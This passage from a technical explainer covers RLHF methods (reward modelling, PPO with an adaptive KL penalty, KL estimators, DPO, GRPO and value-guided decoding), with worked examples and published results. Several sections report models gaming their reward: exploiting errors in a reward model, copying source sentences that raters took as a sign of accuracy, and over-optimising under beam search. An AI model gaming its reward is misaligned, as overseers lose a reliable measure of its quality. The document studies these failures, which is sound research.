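The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning also makes the penalty look somewhat better than it is. Unlike ordinary regret, regret under the KL objective counts closeness to the reference model as part of success, so a learner can have low regret without finding the highest-reward answer. The new bound is also proportional to $1/\beta$. If one ignores all other constants, it drops below $\sqrt{T}$ after about 8,000 rounds at $\beta = 0.1$, but only after about 400 million rounds at $\beta = 0.001$.

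## Fine-tuning with PPO at OpenAI, and the feedback loop that sets the KL penalty

The closed-form optimum and the regret bound both depend on $\beta$, but neither determines which value to choose. Researchers at OpenAI handled this choice differently in two systems that shaped later RLHF. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to continue stories and summarise texts. In the story tasks, a feedback controller adjusted $\beta$ during training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, made InstructGPT by training versions of GPT-3 with up to 175 billion parameters to follow users' instructions, and kept $\beta$ at 0.02 throughout. Much stronger models have since replaced both systems, but developers still use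 the same basic procedure.

### From comparisons to a reward model

Ziegler and colleagues first asked raters to score answers from 1 to 10. Even good raters used the scale differently, and their scores drifted as the model's answers changed. The team therefore had raters pick the best of four answers to the same prompt instead. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons per prompt.

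To turn choices into scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If $r(y)$ is the score of answer $y$, the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(y_1) - r(y_2))}}$$

If two answers have equal scores, the probability that raters prefer either one is 50%. A lead of 1 raises the probability for the higher-scoring answer to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. If raters prefer one answer to another 75% of the time, its score should be higher by $\ln 3 \approx 1.10$.

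The reward model is a language model whose output layer produces a single number instead of token probabilities. Training adjusts it to minimise $-\ln P$, where $P$ is the probability it predicts for the rater's choice. Suppose it scores answer A higher than answer B by 1. The loss is then 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Training widens the gap between the scores slightly in the first case and narrows it more strongly in the second. When raters disagree, these adjustments balance when the predicted probability matches the share of raters who chose A. For choices among four answers, Ziegler and colleagues used the probability $e^{r(y_b)} / \sum_i e^{r(y_i)}$ for the chosen answer $y_b$, which reduces to the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers.

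Because only differences between them count, the scores have no natural zero. Ziegler and colleagues rescaled them to have mean 0 and variance 1 on the reference model's answers, while Ouyang and colleagues shifted them so that answers written by raters averaged 0. The scale matters more than the zero point because the optimal policy depends on $r/\beta$, so doubling every score changes that policy in the same way as halving $\beta$.

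The formula also assumes that a single score per answer can describe everybody's preferences, but raters often disagreed. In Ziegler and colleagues' study, two raters picked the same answer out of four 38% of the time for story sentiment and 46% for summaries, compared with 25% for random choices. Ouyang and colleagues' raters agreed on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models in that study predicted the choices of raters who had supplied training data with 72% accuracy and those of other raters with 70%, about the same rate at which raters agreed with each other.

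### One round of training

The policy starts as a copy of the reference model. For InstructGPT, this was a GPT-3 model that had already learned to imitate answers written by raters. Each round of reinforcement learning then has five steps:

1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts. InstructGPT's batches contained 512 answers.
2. The reward model scores every complete answer.
3. The program subtracts $\beta \ln \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$ from the reward of each token, and adds the answer's score to the reward of the last one.
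4. A critic estimates the expected future reward before each token, and the program computes an advantage for every token from these estimates.
5. Gradient steps raise the probability of tokens with positive advantages, lower that of tokens with negative ones, and bring the critic closer to the rewards that followed.

The penalty in step 3 averages $\beta$ times the KL divergence, because the policy itself produced the tokens. Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model without the penalty, and its stories became strings of disconnected words such as "easily" and "instantly".

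The following table works through an answer with three tokens and a score of 1, with $\beta = 0.1$. The critic's estimates are invented.

| Token | Policy's probability | Reference probability | Reward | Critic's estimate before the token | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.07 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.36 |

The last column uses generalised advantage estimation (GAE), the method that *Beyond the Boundaries of Proximal Policy Optimization* (2024) gives as part of a standard training round. It starts from the critic's error at each token:

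$$\delta_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

Here the errors are 0.13, −0.10 and 0.36. The advantage of a token is its own error plus the later errors, discounted by a factor $\lambda$ per token. With $\lambda = 0.95$, the second token's advantage is $-0.10 + 0.95 \times 0.36 = 0.24$. The critic's estimate fell after this token, but the answer ended better than the critic had predicted, so the token receives part of the credit. With $\lambda = 0$, its advantage would be −0.10 and depend entirely on the critic's estimates. With $\lambda = 1$, the advantage uses all the rewards that followed, which removes the bias from later estimates but increases the variance.

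### Clipping as a substitute for a trust region

The update in step 5 can be too large, just as too large a gradient descent step on the regulator's gain could make the system unstable. In a language model, the advantages are estimated for the policy that wrote the answers, so they become less reliable as the updated policy moves away from it.

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) limits this movement explicitly. Let $\pi_{\text{old}}$ be the policy that wrote the answers and $\pi_\theta$ the policy after the update. The ratio $\rho_t$ is a token's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the old one. TRPO solves

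$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}[\rho_t A_t] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{old}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)\big] \le \delta$$

where $A_t$ is the advantage and $\delta$ sets the size of the trusted region. According to *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024), solving such a constrained problem at every update makes TRPO very inefficient and hard to apply to large models.

Schulman and colleagues proposed a cheaper method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). It drops the constraint and changes the objective instead:

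$$\max_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)\big]$$

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range from $1-\epsilon$ to $1+\epsilon$ with the nearest limit. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$. Suppose a token had a probability of 0.10 and a positive advantage. The objective improves until the probability reaches 0.12 and then stays flat, so the token contributes no gradient beyond that point. If the advantage is negative, the objective improves until the probability falls to 0.08 and then stays flat. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms matters when the probability has moved in the wrong direction. If other updates have lowered the probability of the token with the positive advantage to 0.07, the unclipped term is smaller, and its gradient still pushes the probability back up.

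PPO needs only ordinary gradient steps, but clipping doesn't enforce a limit on how far the policy moves. All tokens share the same network, so an update for one token can push another token's probability ratio past the clipping threshold. Clipping also has no effect on the first gradient step after sampling, when every ratio is 1. InstructGPT divided each batch into eight parts and used each part once, so clipping could take effect only from the second part onwards.

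Clipping also does not limit the total distance from the reference model, because the old policy in the ratio changes with every batch. InstructGPT's training ran for 500 batches. If a token's probability rose by 20% in each batch, it would be more than ten times as high after 13. The KL penalty discourages such accumulated changes.

### What the two systems achieved

In the story tasks, Ziegler and colleagues asked for continuations that were either positive or vividly descriptive. Raters preferred models fine-tuned on 5,000 comparisons per task to the original model in 88% of cases for sentiment and 86% for description. Training on more comparisons brought no clear improvement. Raters also preferred the sentiment model in 77% of cases to one trained on the scores of a classifier for product reviews.

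To check the optimisation, Ziegler and colleagues used this classifier as a known reward function and simulated the raters. Training with between 20,000 and 60,000 simulated comparisons gave almost the same result as training directly on the reward. They also estimated the closed-form optimum by reweighting samples from the reference model. After two million training answers, the policy's reward was still noticeably lower than the optimum at the same KL divergence, although longer training closed most of the gap.

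The summaries were less successful. The models trained on 60,000 labels copied whole sentences from the source, 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people in 96% of cases for Reddit and 84% for news, but they liked the source's first three sentences slightly better than either model's summaries. Ziegler and colleagues had told raters to penalise inaccuracy but not copying, and they suspected that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick test of accuracy. Copying did help with accuracy. Of the 30 summaries checked for each source, 26 for Reddit and 29 for news contained only supported statements.

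They blamed data quality, which was hard to control because they collected labels continuously while the policy was changing. They recommended collecting labels in separate batches. Ouyang and colleagues later took most of their comparisons from models that hadn't yet gone through reinforcement learning.

InstructGPT's training used about 13,000 prompts with example answers for the imitation step, 33,000 prompts with rankings for the reward model, and 31,000 prompts without labels for PPO. About 40 contractors supplied the labels. They preferred answers from the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, they preferred InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made up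 facts in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

PPO accounts for only part of the improvement in these comparisons, since training on written answers had already improved GPT-3 considerably. But raters preferred the PPO models to models trained only by imitation. Most of the test prompts came from users of earlier InstructGPT versions, which might have put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the results were similar on prompts written for GPT-3. Raters who hadn't supplied any training data also had similar preferences.

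A preference for the smaller model also doesn't mean that it had more knowledge or skill. PPO reduced performance on several public tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues limited these drops by mixing in updates that trained the model to predict ordinary internet text. They also asked raters to put helpfulness first when comparing answers for the reward model, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation.

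### A feedback controller for $\beta$

Ziegler and colleagues noticed that runs with the same $\beta$ but different random seeds sometimes ended at very different distances from the reference model, which made them hard to compare. In the story tasks they therefore chose the distance and let a controller find $\beta$:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_t \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\, e_t)$$

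This is a real feedback loop, with all the parts of a thermostat:

| Part of the loop | In fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Setpoint | 6 nats for descriptive stories, 10 nats for positive ones |
| Measurement | The KL divergence, estimated from sampled answers |
| Error | The relative deviation from the setpoint, limited to ±0.2 |
| Gain | 0.1 |
| Control input | $\beta$ |
| Controlled system | The language model and its PPO updates |

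For example, take a setpoint of 6 nats, a starting value of $\beta = 0.1$ and three invented measurements:

| Step | Measured KL | Relative deviation | Error after clipping | New $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.0 nats | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.1000 × 1.02 = 0.1020 |
| 2 | 6.6 nats | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.1020 × 1.01 = 0.1030 |
| 3 | 5.4 nats | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.1030 × 0.99 = 0.1020 |

When the policy is too far away, $\beta$ rises, and the next updates give more weight to staying close. Clipping limits each change to 2%, so doubling $\beta$ takes at least 35 steps. A single noisy measurement therefore has little effect.

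Ziegler and colleagues call this a proportional controller in log-space because each change in $\ln \beta$ is roughly proportional to the error. Control engineers would call it an integral controller because $\ln \beta$ itself accumulates all past errors. When the error reaches zero, $\beta$ therefore keeps its current value. Under pure proportional control, it would return to its default, so a run that needed a different $\beta$ would settle away from its setpoint.

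Integral control has a well-known weakness called windup. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so the divergence is zero and the error is at its lower limit. The controller cuts $\beta$ by 2% per step until the divergence reaches 80% of the setpoint. If this takes 100 steps, $\beta$ falls to 13% of its initial value. The penalty is then weak as the divergence approaches the setpoint, so it may overshoot.

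If training reaches the optimum for each $\beta$, the loop settles at the $\beta$ whose optimal policy is at the chosen distance from the reference model. In the earlier example with three answers, a setpoint of 1.21 nats would give $\beta = 0.5$. The loop also corrects for the scale of the rewards. If all scores doubled, the controller would double $\beta$ and arrive at the same policy, whereas with a fixed $\beta$ the policy would move further from the reference model. Some setpoints can't be reached. A model that always gives the best of the three answers is 2.30 nats from the reference model, so with a setpoint of 3 nats the controller would keep lowering $\beta$ towards zero.

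The controller regulates the policy's distance from the reference model but doesn't measure quality. A policy can be 10 nats away because it writes better stories or because it exploits an error in the reward model. A bug in Ziegler and colleagues' code reversed the sign of the reward and also affected the sign of the KL penalty, so training still kept the text natural. Since the instructions told raters to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model learned to write nothing else. The team was asleep and found out only after training had finished. A normal KL reading wouldn't have alerted them. They suggested giving raters a way to stop training, as Toyota's workers can stop an assembly line.

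People can also close the loop by hand. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), another OpenAI project, the researchers generally picked $\beta$ informally so that the divergence ended in a range they considered reasonable. They tried 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and used 0.02 for most runs. Tuning by hand requires a new run for each correction, but it avoids windup.

*Proximal Policy Gradient* (2020) describes a similar adaptive KL penalty in the original PPO algorithm, as the alternative to clipping. That penalty applies to the distance from the previous policy, while Ziegler and colleagues' controller regulates the distance from a fixed reference model.

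### Measuring the divergence

A controller can be only as accurate as its measurement, and no program can compute the exact KL divergence over all possible answers. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, studied the two most common ways to estimate it from sampled tokens. If $q = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s) / \pi(a \mid s)$, they are

$$K_1 = -\ln q, \qquad K_3 = q - 1 - \ln q$$

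Suppose the policy outputs "yes" with probability 0.6 and "no" with probability 0.4, and the reference model gives each 0.5. The true KL divergence is 0.020 nats. $K_1$ is 0.182 when the policy outputs "yes" and −0.223 when it outputs "no", while $K_3$ is 0.016 for "yes" and 0.027 for "no". Both average 0.020, but $K_3$ is never negative and varies much less here.

A better estimate of the KL divergence doesn't necessarily give a better gradient. Changing the policy changes both the estimate for a given token and which tokens the policy produces, and a full gradient would have to account for both effects. Subtracting the estimate from the reward and using the policy gradient, as OpenAI did, accounts only for the second effect, while adding the estimate to the loss function and differentiating it directly accounts only for the first.

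In the "yes" and "no" example, the probability of "yes" is $1/(1+e^{-\theta})$, and the correct average gradient of the penalty with respect to $\theta$ is 0.097. The table also shows what Shah and colleagues observed when they trained language models.

| Estimator and placement | Average gradient in the example | Training |
|---|---|---|
| $K_1$ in the reward | 0.097 | Stable |
| $K_1$ in the loss | 0 | Often unstable |
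| $K_3$ in the reward | −0.003 | Partial or complete collapse |
| $K_3$ in the loss | 0.100 | Stable |

With $K_1$ in the loss, the penalty's gradient is zero on average and adds only noise, because the average of $\nabla \ln \pi$ is zero. This is also why a baseline doesn't change the policy gradient on average. With $K_3$ in the reward, the gradient in the example has the wrong sign, so the penalty pushes the policy slightly away from the reference model. With $K_3$ in the loss, the gradient in the example is close to the correct value, but it is the gradient of the forward KL divergence for each token. GRPO, an algorithm that replaces the critic and is covered in the next section, made this version popular.

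Shah and colleagues trained two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on mathematics problems with a checker as the reward. Of the two stable versions, $K_1$ in the reward did better than $K_3$ in the loss. For the Qwen model at $\beta = 0.05$, the advantage averaged 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions outside the training domain. For the Llama model, it was 16% on mathematics and 4% on science. These results support putting the KL penalty in the reward, as OpenAI had done since 2019, although Shah and colleagues didn't test this with a learned reward model.

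### Oscillation, entropy collapse and critic drift

PPO training can fail even when the KL gradient is correct. The policy, the critic and sometimes $\beta$ all change at the same time, and each reacts to the others with a delay. Practitioners know several resulting problems:

- **Reward oscillation.** The average reward rises and falls repeatedly, sometimes with sudden crashes.
- **Entropy collapse.** Entropy measures how random the policy's choices are. If four tokens are equally likely, it is 1.39 nats, and if one has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, it is 0.17 nats. When it gets this low, the policy rarely tries alternatives, so it collects little evidence about whether they would be better.
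- **Critic drift.** The critic has to follow a policy that keeps changing. If the policy's average reward rises from 0.5 to 0.7 while the critic still predicts 0.5, an answer with a reward of 0.6 gets a positive advantage although it is worse than average.

Maity (2026), in *SAFE*, gives an example from a run with two critics and a standard KL penalty. Within 150 steps, the KL estimate rose from −0.09 to 2.89 and the reward fell from 0.71 to 0.41. Maity blames the collapse partly on controllers that treat a negative KL estimate as a sign that everything is fine, and relax the penalty. SAFE adds several mechanisms to PPO:

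- Two critics estimate each value, and the program combines them into a number close to the lower one.
- The KL penalty is zero below a threshold and grows with the square of the excess above it.
- A multiplier strengthens this penalty when entropy is low. If entropy falls from 4 to 1, the multiplier rises from 0.5 to 1.8.
- A PID controller, the most common type in industry, moves the threshold between 0.1 and 0.6. Its three terms respond to the current error, the sum of past errors and the latest change in the error. The error is the rate at which the reward is improving, minus a target of 0.001 per step.

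Maity compared SAFE with PPO on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 5,000 prompts, one reward model and 2,000 training steps with batches of 16.

| Measure | PPO | SAFE |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward during training | 0.689 | 0.725 |
| Reward in the last 50 steps | 0.726 | 0.729 |
| Standard deviation of the reward | 0.079 | 0.029 |
| Reward crashes of more than 20% | 2 | 0 |
| Spikes in the critic's loss | 28 | 435 |

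SAFE's reward was steadier than PPO's, but their final rewards were almost the same, and SAFE's critic was less stable. An intermediate version with two critics and a simpler asymmetric penalty had 1,256 spikes. It also had as many reward crashes as PPO and a lower average reward. Maity acknowledges that SAFE has more than eight settings to tune by hand and that the experiments don't separate the effects of its parts. The significance tests can't establish that another run would give the same result, because they compare individual training steps, which aren't independent. The only measure of quality was the reward model's score.

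A control engineer would also question the design's sensor, which is its estimate of the KL. Maity uses the average of $K_1$ and explains negative values as sampling noise during exploration. Noise can make the average of a small batch negative, but over 2,000 steps the average should be positive if the answers come from the policy being measured. The intermediate version averaged −0.24 over its whole run, which suggests either that the program evaluated a different policy from the one that wrote the answers or that the calculation contains an error. For SAFE itself, one of Maity's tables gives a mean KL of 0.173 and another gives −0.053. A penalty that acts only on positive estimates does nothing when an error makes the estimate negative.

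The PID loop's setpoint, a reward improvement of 0.001 per step, is also unrealistic. It would add 2.0 to the reward over the run, but SAFE's average reward rose by only 0.02 between the first and last thirds of training. The error is therefore negative most of the time, and the sum of past errors drifts towards its lower limit, where it no longer responds to small changes. When the reward does rise quickly, the loop raises the threshold and lets the policy move further away. This is sensible if the answers are improving, but if the policy has found an error in the reward model, it gives the policy more room to exploit that error.

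Maity hypothesizes that the cautious critics will counteract this exploitation by making unusually high rewards less attractive, but did not test this. However, SAFE computes the advantage as the reward minus the critic's estimate, so a lower estimate for an answer raises that answer's advantage.

### The KL term in current training

Shah and colleagues describe KL regularisation as ubiquitous in reinforcement learning for language models, but developers now apply it at very different strengths and in different places. PPO-based RLHF usually subtracts the penalty from the reward, while GRPO and related methods add it to the loss. When the reward comes from a checker, the policy needs less protection from errors in a learned reward model, so developers have more reason to use a small coefficient or none. In Shah and colleagues' experiments, smaller coefficients improved results in mathematics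 when the policy trained on its own fresh answers. Some developers may also have removed the penalty unintentionally by putting $K_1$ in the loss, where it has no effect on average, whatever the value of $\beta$.

The KL penalty can also stabilise asynchronous training, which large projects choose for speed. Some computers generate answers with an older copy of the policy while others update the current one, so the data is always somewhat out of date. Shah and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on arithmetic puzzles this way. Training was unstable without a KL penalty, but a coefficient of just 0.005 stabilised it, provided they used one of the two stable estimator versions.

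Developers can also keep the penalty and update the reference model. Shah and colleagues cite earlier work in which regularly resetting the reference model to the current policy closed the performance gap between training with and without a penalty. Each reset brings the measured divergence back to zero, so the penalty limits only how far the policy moves between resets. The policy's total distance from the original model can keep growing.

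## Fine-tuning with and without a value function: DPO, GRPO and token-level Q-learning

In optimal control, finding the value function solves the problem, because the best action then follows from looking one step ahead. PPO still learns a value function, but only as a critic that helps to train the policy. Two popular successors, DPO and GRPO, have no critic. DPO trains the policy directly on human comparisons, and GRPO compares each answer with other answers to the same prompt. Other researchers have instead made a learned value function the main component again.

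### Deriving DPO from the closed-form optimum

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the optimal policy of KL control, in which each answer's probability is $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$ divided by $Z$. Since $Z$ is a sum over too many answers to compute, they solve the formula for the reward instead:

$$r(y) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta \ln Z$$

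The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so they share the same $Z$, and it cancels:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A language model can compute every probability on the right-hand side. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) replaces $\pi^*$ with the model being trained, $\pi$, and minimises $-\ln P$ over the raters' choices. Developers train reward models with the same loss, but DPO uses the implicit reward, $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, instead of the reward model's score.

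In the earlier example with three answers, the rewards were 0, 1 and 2, and the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ changed the answers' probabilities from 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37. The implicit rewards are −0.68, 0.32 and 1.32. Each is lower than the true reward by $\ln Z = 0.68$, so the differences between them are the same. Shifting all the rewards by the same constant changes neither the preferences nor the optimal policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO can represent any set of preferences that fits the Bradley–Terry formula.

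Each DPO update raises the probability of the preferred answer and lowers that of the other, with a weight that depends on how wrong the implicit rewards are. At the start, these rewards are all zero and the weight is 0.5. If the preferred answer's reward is 2 higher than the other's, the weight falls to 0.12, and if it is 2 lower, the weight rises to 0.88. In a version without this weighting, the model's text degenerated.

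DPO therefore needs no reward model, critic or sampling during training. It is a direct method in the sense used by Sutton and colleagues in their 1991 paper, because it learns a policy without first estimating the unknown reward, just as Q-learning does without first estimating the unknown dynamics.

Rafailov and colleagues first tested DPO on film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. Across 22 training runs, DPO achieved a higher reward than PPO at every KL divergence, even when PPO could use the true reward. Since both methods have the same optimum, PPO's shortfall in that case came from the optimisation, not from an inaccurate reward model.

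On Reddit posts, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to ones written by people about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, the figures were 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO. Human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's in 58% of comparisons. The evidence on dialogue is weaker because Rafailov and colleagues couldn't get a publicly available PPO model to beat a 2.8-billion-parameter base model. They instead compared DPO with the best of 128 sampled answers, as a rough substitute for PPO. The largest models tested had 6 billion parameters.

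### The language model as a Q-function

DPO treats a whole answer as one action, while PPO works token by token. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, showed that DPO also has a token-by-token reading. The optimal policy of KL control satisfies

$$\beta \ln \frac{\pi^*(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

The left side is the implicit reward of a single token, and the right side is its advantage. Since each token leads to one known text, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the value of the text with that token added, or the final score if the token ends the answer. When the advantages of all the tokens are added up, the intermediate values cancel, leaving the score minus the value of the prompt. The value of the prompt is $\beta \ln Z$, which cancels when two answers are compared, as before.

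In the three-answer example, A was "No", while B and C both started with "Yes" and differed in the next token. The implicit rewards divide as follows:

| Answer | First token | Second token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.68 | | −0.68 |
| B | 0.77 | −0.45 | 0.32 |
| C | 0.77 | 0.55 | 1.32 |

"Yes" gets credit because it makes the best answer reachable, and the second token of B loses credit because it rules that answer out. The raters compared only complete answers, but a model that fits their choices perfectly assigns credit to individual tokens.

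A language model computes a number called a logit for each possible next token, then exponentiates and normalises the logits to get probabilities. The optimal policy has the same form, so we can read the logits, multiplied by $\beta$, as Q-values that include the reference model's log-probability. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that every language model is the optimal Q-function for some reward.

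This claim is weaker than it may seem, because even a badly trained model is optimal for some reward, though not the one its developers wanted. According to the paper, the training data determine how close the learned advantages are to the true ones. Logits also don't determine the value of a state, since adding the same number to all of them leaves the probabilities unchanged. In the warm room, a controller could compute from such logits that heating is better than switching off by 0.5, but not that the costs are 2 and 2.5. The difference is enough to choose an action, but not to estimate how well an unfinished answer is going, as a critic does.

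The experiments used a 2.8-billion-parameter model that summarised Reddit posts. For a post about a job offer, Rafailov and colleagues changed the salary in a correct summary from 38,000 to 250,000 and the entry-level job to a management position. The trained model gave the altered words low implicit rewards, while the rewards for the other words stayed almost the same. Rafailov and colleagues call this a qualitative result and ask for larger studies.

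They also tested beam search, which keeps several promising partial texts at each step instead of one. In theory, searching for the most probable text under an optimal DPO model is equivalent to searching with a reward and a value function. Keeping five texts improved the win rate by 10–15%, as judged by GPT-4 on 256 prompts. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell, which they interpreted as reward over-optimisation.

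The same theory explains why DPO often lowers the probability of the preferred answers as well as the rejected ones. The implicit reward, averaged over the reference model's own answers, is $-\beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, which is negative whenever the policy differs from the reference model. Developers often first train the reference model to imitate the preferred answers, so those answers resemble its own and must lose probability on average.

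The probability can go to answers that nobody has compared. If raters had compared only A and B, the data would fix the ratio of B's probability to A's at 0.78 but leave C's probability undetermined. Probabilities of 0.35, 0.27 and 0.37 for A, B and C would fit, but so would 0.05, 0.04 and 0.91. PPO samples from the current policy, so its reward model would at least score C before C became that common.

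### GRPO and the average of a group

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train DeepSeek-V3 and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. GRPO keeps PPO's clipped updates but drops the critic. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a critic is typically as large as the policy, so dropping it saves a lot of memory. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that a critic is hard to train when only the last token receives a reward.

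For each question, the policy writes a group of answers, and a checker or reward model scores them. As *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) writes it, the advantage of answer $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

and every token in the answer gets this same advantage. Suppose the policy writes four answers, of which two are correct and score 1, and two are wrong and score 0. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation. The correct answers therefore have an advantage of $(1 - 0.5)/0.5 = 1$ and the wrong ones $(0 - 0.5)/0.5 = -1$. Other results give other advantages:

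| Correct answers out of four | Advantage of a correct answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | |

GRPO gives a correct answer a larger advantage when fewer answers in its group are correct. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, only the KL term contributes a gradient. This happens often on hard questions. If the policy solves a question 5% of the time, 81% of groups of four have no correct answer, compared with 4% of groups of 64. Lambert notes that developers often use far more samples per prompt with GRPO than with PPO. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) stores samples with a nonzero advantage and updates the model only when there are enough to fill a batch.

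The group's mean still estimates a value function, but only for one state, the prompt. GRPO can estimate this value by sampling because a program can restart a text from the same prompt any number of times, whereas an engineer can rarely return a chemical plant to exactly the same state 64 times. But GRPO has no estimates for later states, so if a solution contains fifty correct lines and then a mistake, GRPO lowers the probability of the correct lines as well as the mistake.

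The 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model solved 51.7% of the problems in MATH, a test made up of competition problems, close to GPT-4's performance at the time. DeepSeek credited both GRPO and a training set of 120 billion math tokens, so this figure doesn't show how GRPO compares with PPO.

### The case for treating an answer as one step

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argue that fine-tuning on single answers doesn't require modelling partial answers, because the reward comes only at the end and nothing unpredictable happens between tokens. They treat the prompt as the only state and the complete answer as a single action.

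To test this, they removed parts of PPO one at a time. The GAE parameter $\lambda$ sets how far the advantages rely on later rewards instead of the critic's estimates. The reward rose with each increase in $\lambda$ from 0 to 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the critic serves only as a baseline. Turning off clipping made no meaningful difference, and PPO had clipped less than 5% of the loss on average.

They attribute both results to where training starts. A robot controller usually starts with random parameters, so its gradients vary widely, and a critic's bias is worth accepting in exchange for lower variance. A pretrained language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so a critic has less variance to remove.

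A basic REINFORCE-style policy gradient had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's across the models and datasets tested. The best method, REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), uses the average score of the other answers to the same prompt as each answer's baseline. If two of four answers are correct, each correct answer gets an advantage of $1 - \frac{1}{3} = 0.67$ and each incorrect answer gets $0 - \frac{2}{3} = -0.67$. Within a single group, these advantages differ from GRPO's only in scale. RLOO also outperformed DPO, so reinforcement learning itself is not necessarily why PPO did worse than DPO.

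*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) points out that without discounting, the one-step and token-by-token views have the same objective, so the dispute is about estimation. If a learner could accurately estimate how well a partial answer is going, it could reward the good steps and penalise the bad ones, and would need fewer answers to learn from. Ahmadian and colleagues' results suggest that PPO's value functions weren't accurate enough to help.

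### Steering a frozen model with a value function

In *Controlled Decoding from Language Models*, Mudgal, Lee and colleagues (2024) leave the language model unchanged and train only a value function, which guides the model while it writes. This value function, which they call a prefix scorer, predicts the average score an unfinished answer would get if the frozen model completed it.

Mudgal and colleagues trained the value function in two ways. The first, based on an earlier method called FUDGE, fits the prediction for every partial answer to the score of the finished one. The second, CD-Q, uses the Bellman equation, which requires the value of a text to equal the average value of the texts one token longer. Despite its name, CD-Q evaluates a fixed policy, so it avoids the maximisation over actions that makes Q-learning harder to stabilise. But it still combines bootstrapping, a neural network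 and data from other sources, which together form the deadly triad. Mudgal and colleagues mention that a simple modification would make CD-Q provably convergent.

The simplest way to use the scorer is to multiply the frozen model's probability for each token by $e^{V/\beta}$, where $V$ is the predicted value after that token. The resulting policy differs slightly from the optimum for complete answers. In the three-answer example, the frozen model's average score after "Yes" is 1.33, so "Yes" gets a probability of 0.62 at $\beta = 1$. The optimum is 0.65 because the policy will also steer the next token.

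The other way is to generate the answer in blocks. The frozen model generates $K$ continuations of a fixed length, the scorer picks the best, and this repeats until the answer ends. The natural comparison is best-of-$K$, which generates $K$ complete answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

Mudgal and colleagues tested these methods with PaLM 2-XXS, a small Google model, and compared them with PPO, DPO and IPO, a variant of DPO. The results depended on the task:

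- **Longer replies.** With length as the reward, blockwise CD-Q with $K = 6$ did about as well as best-of-50 and better than all the methods that retrain the model.
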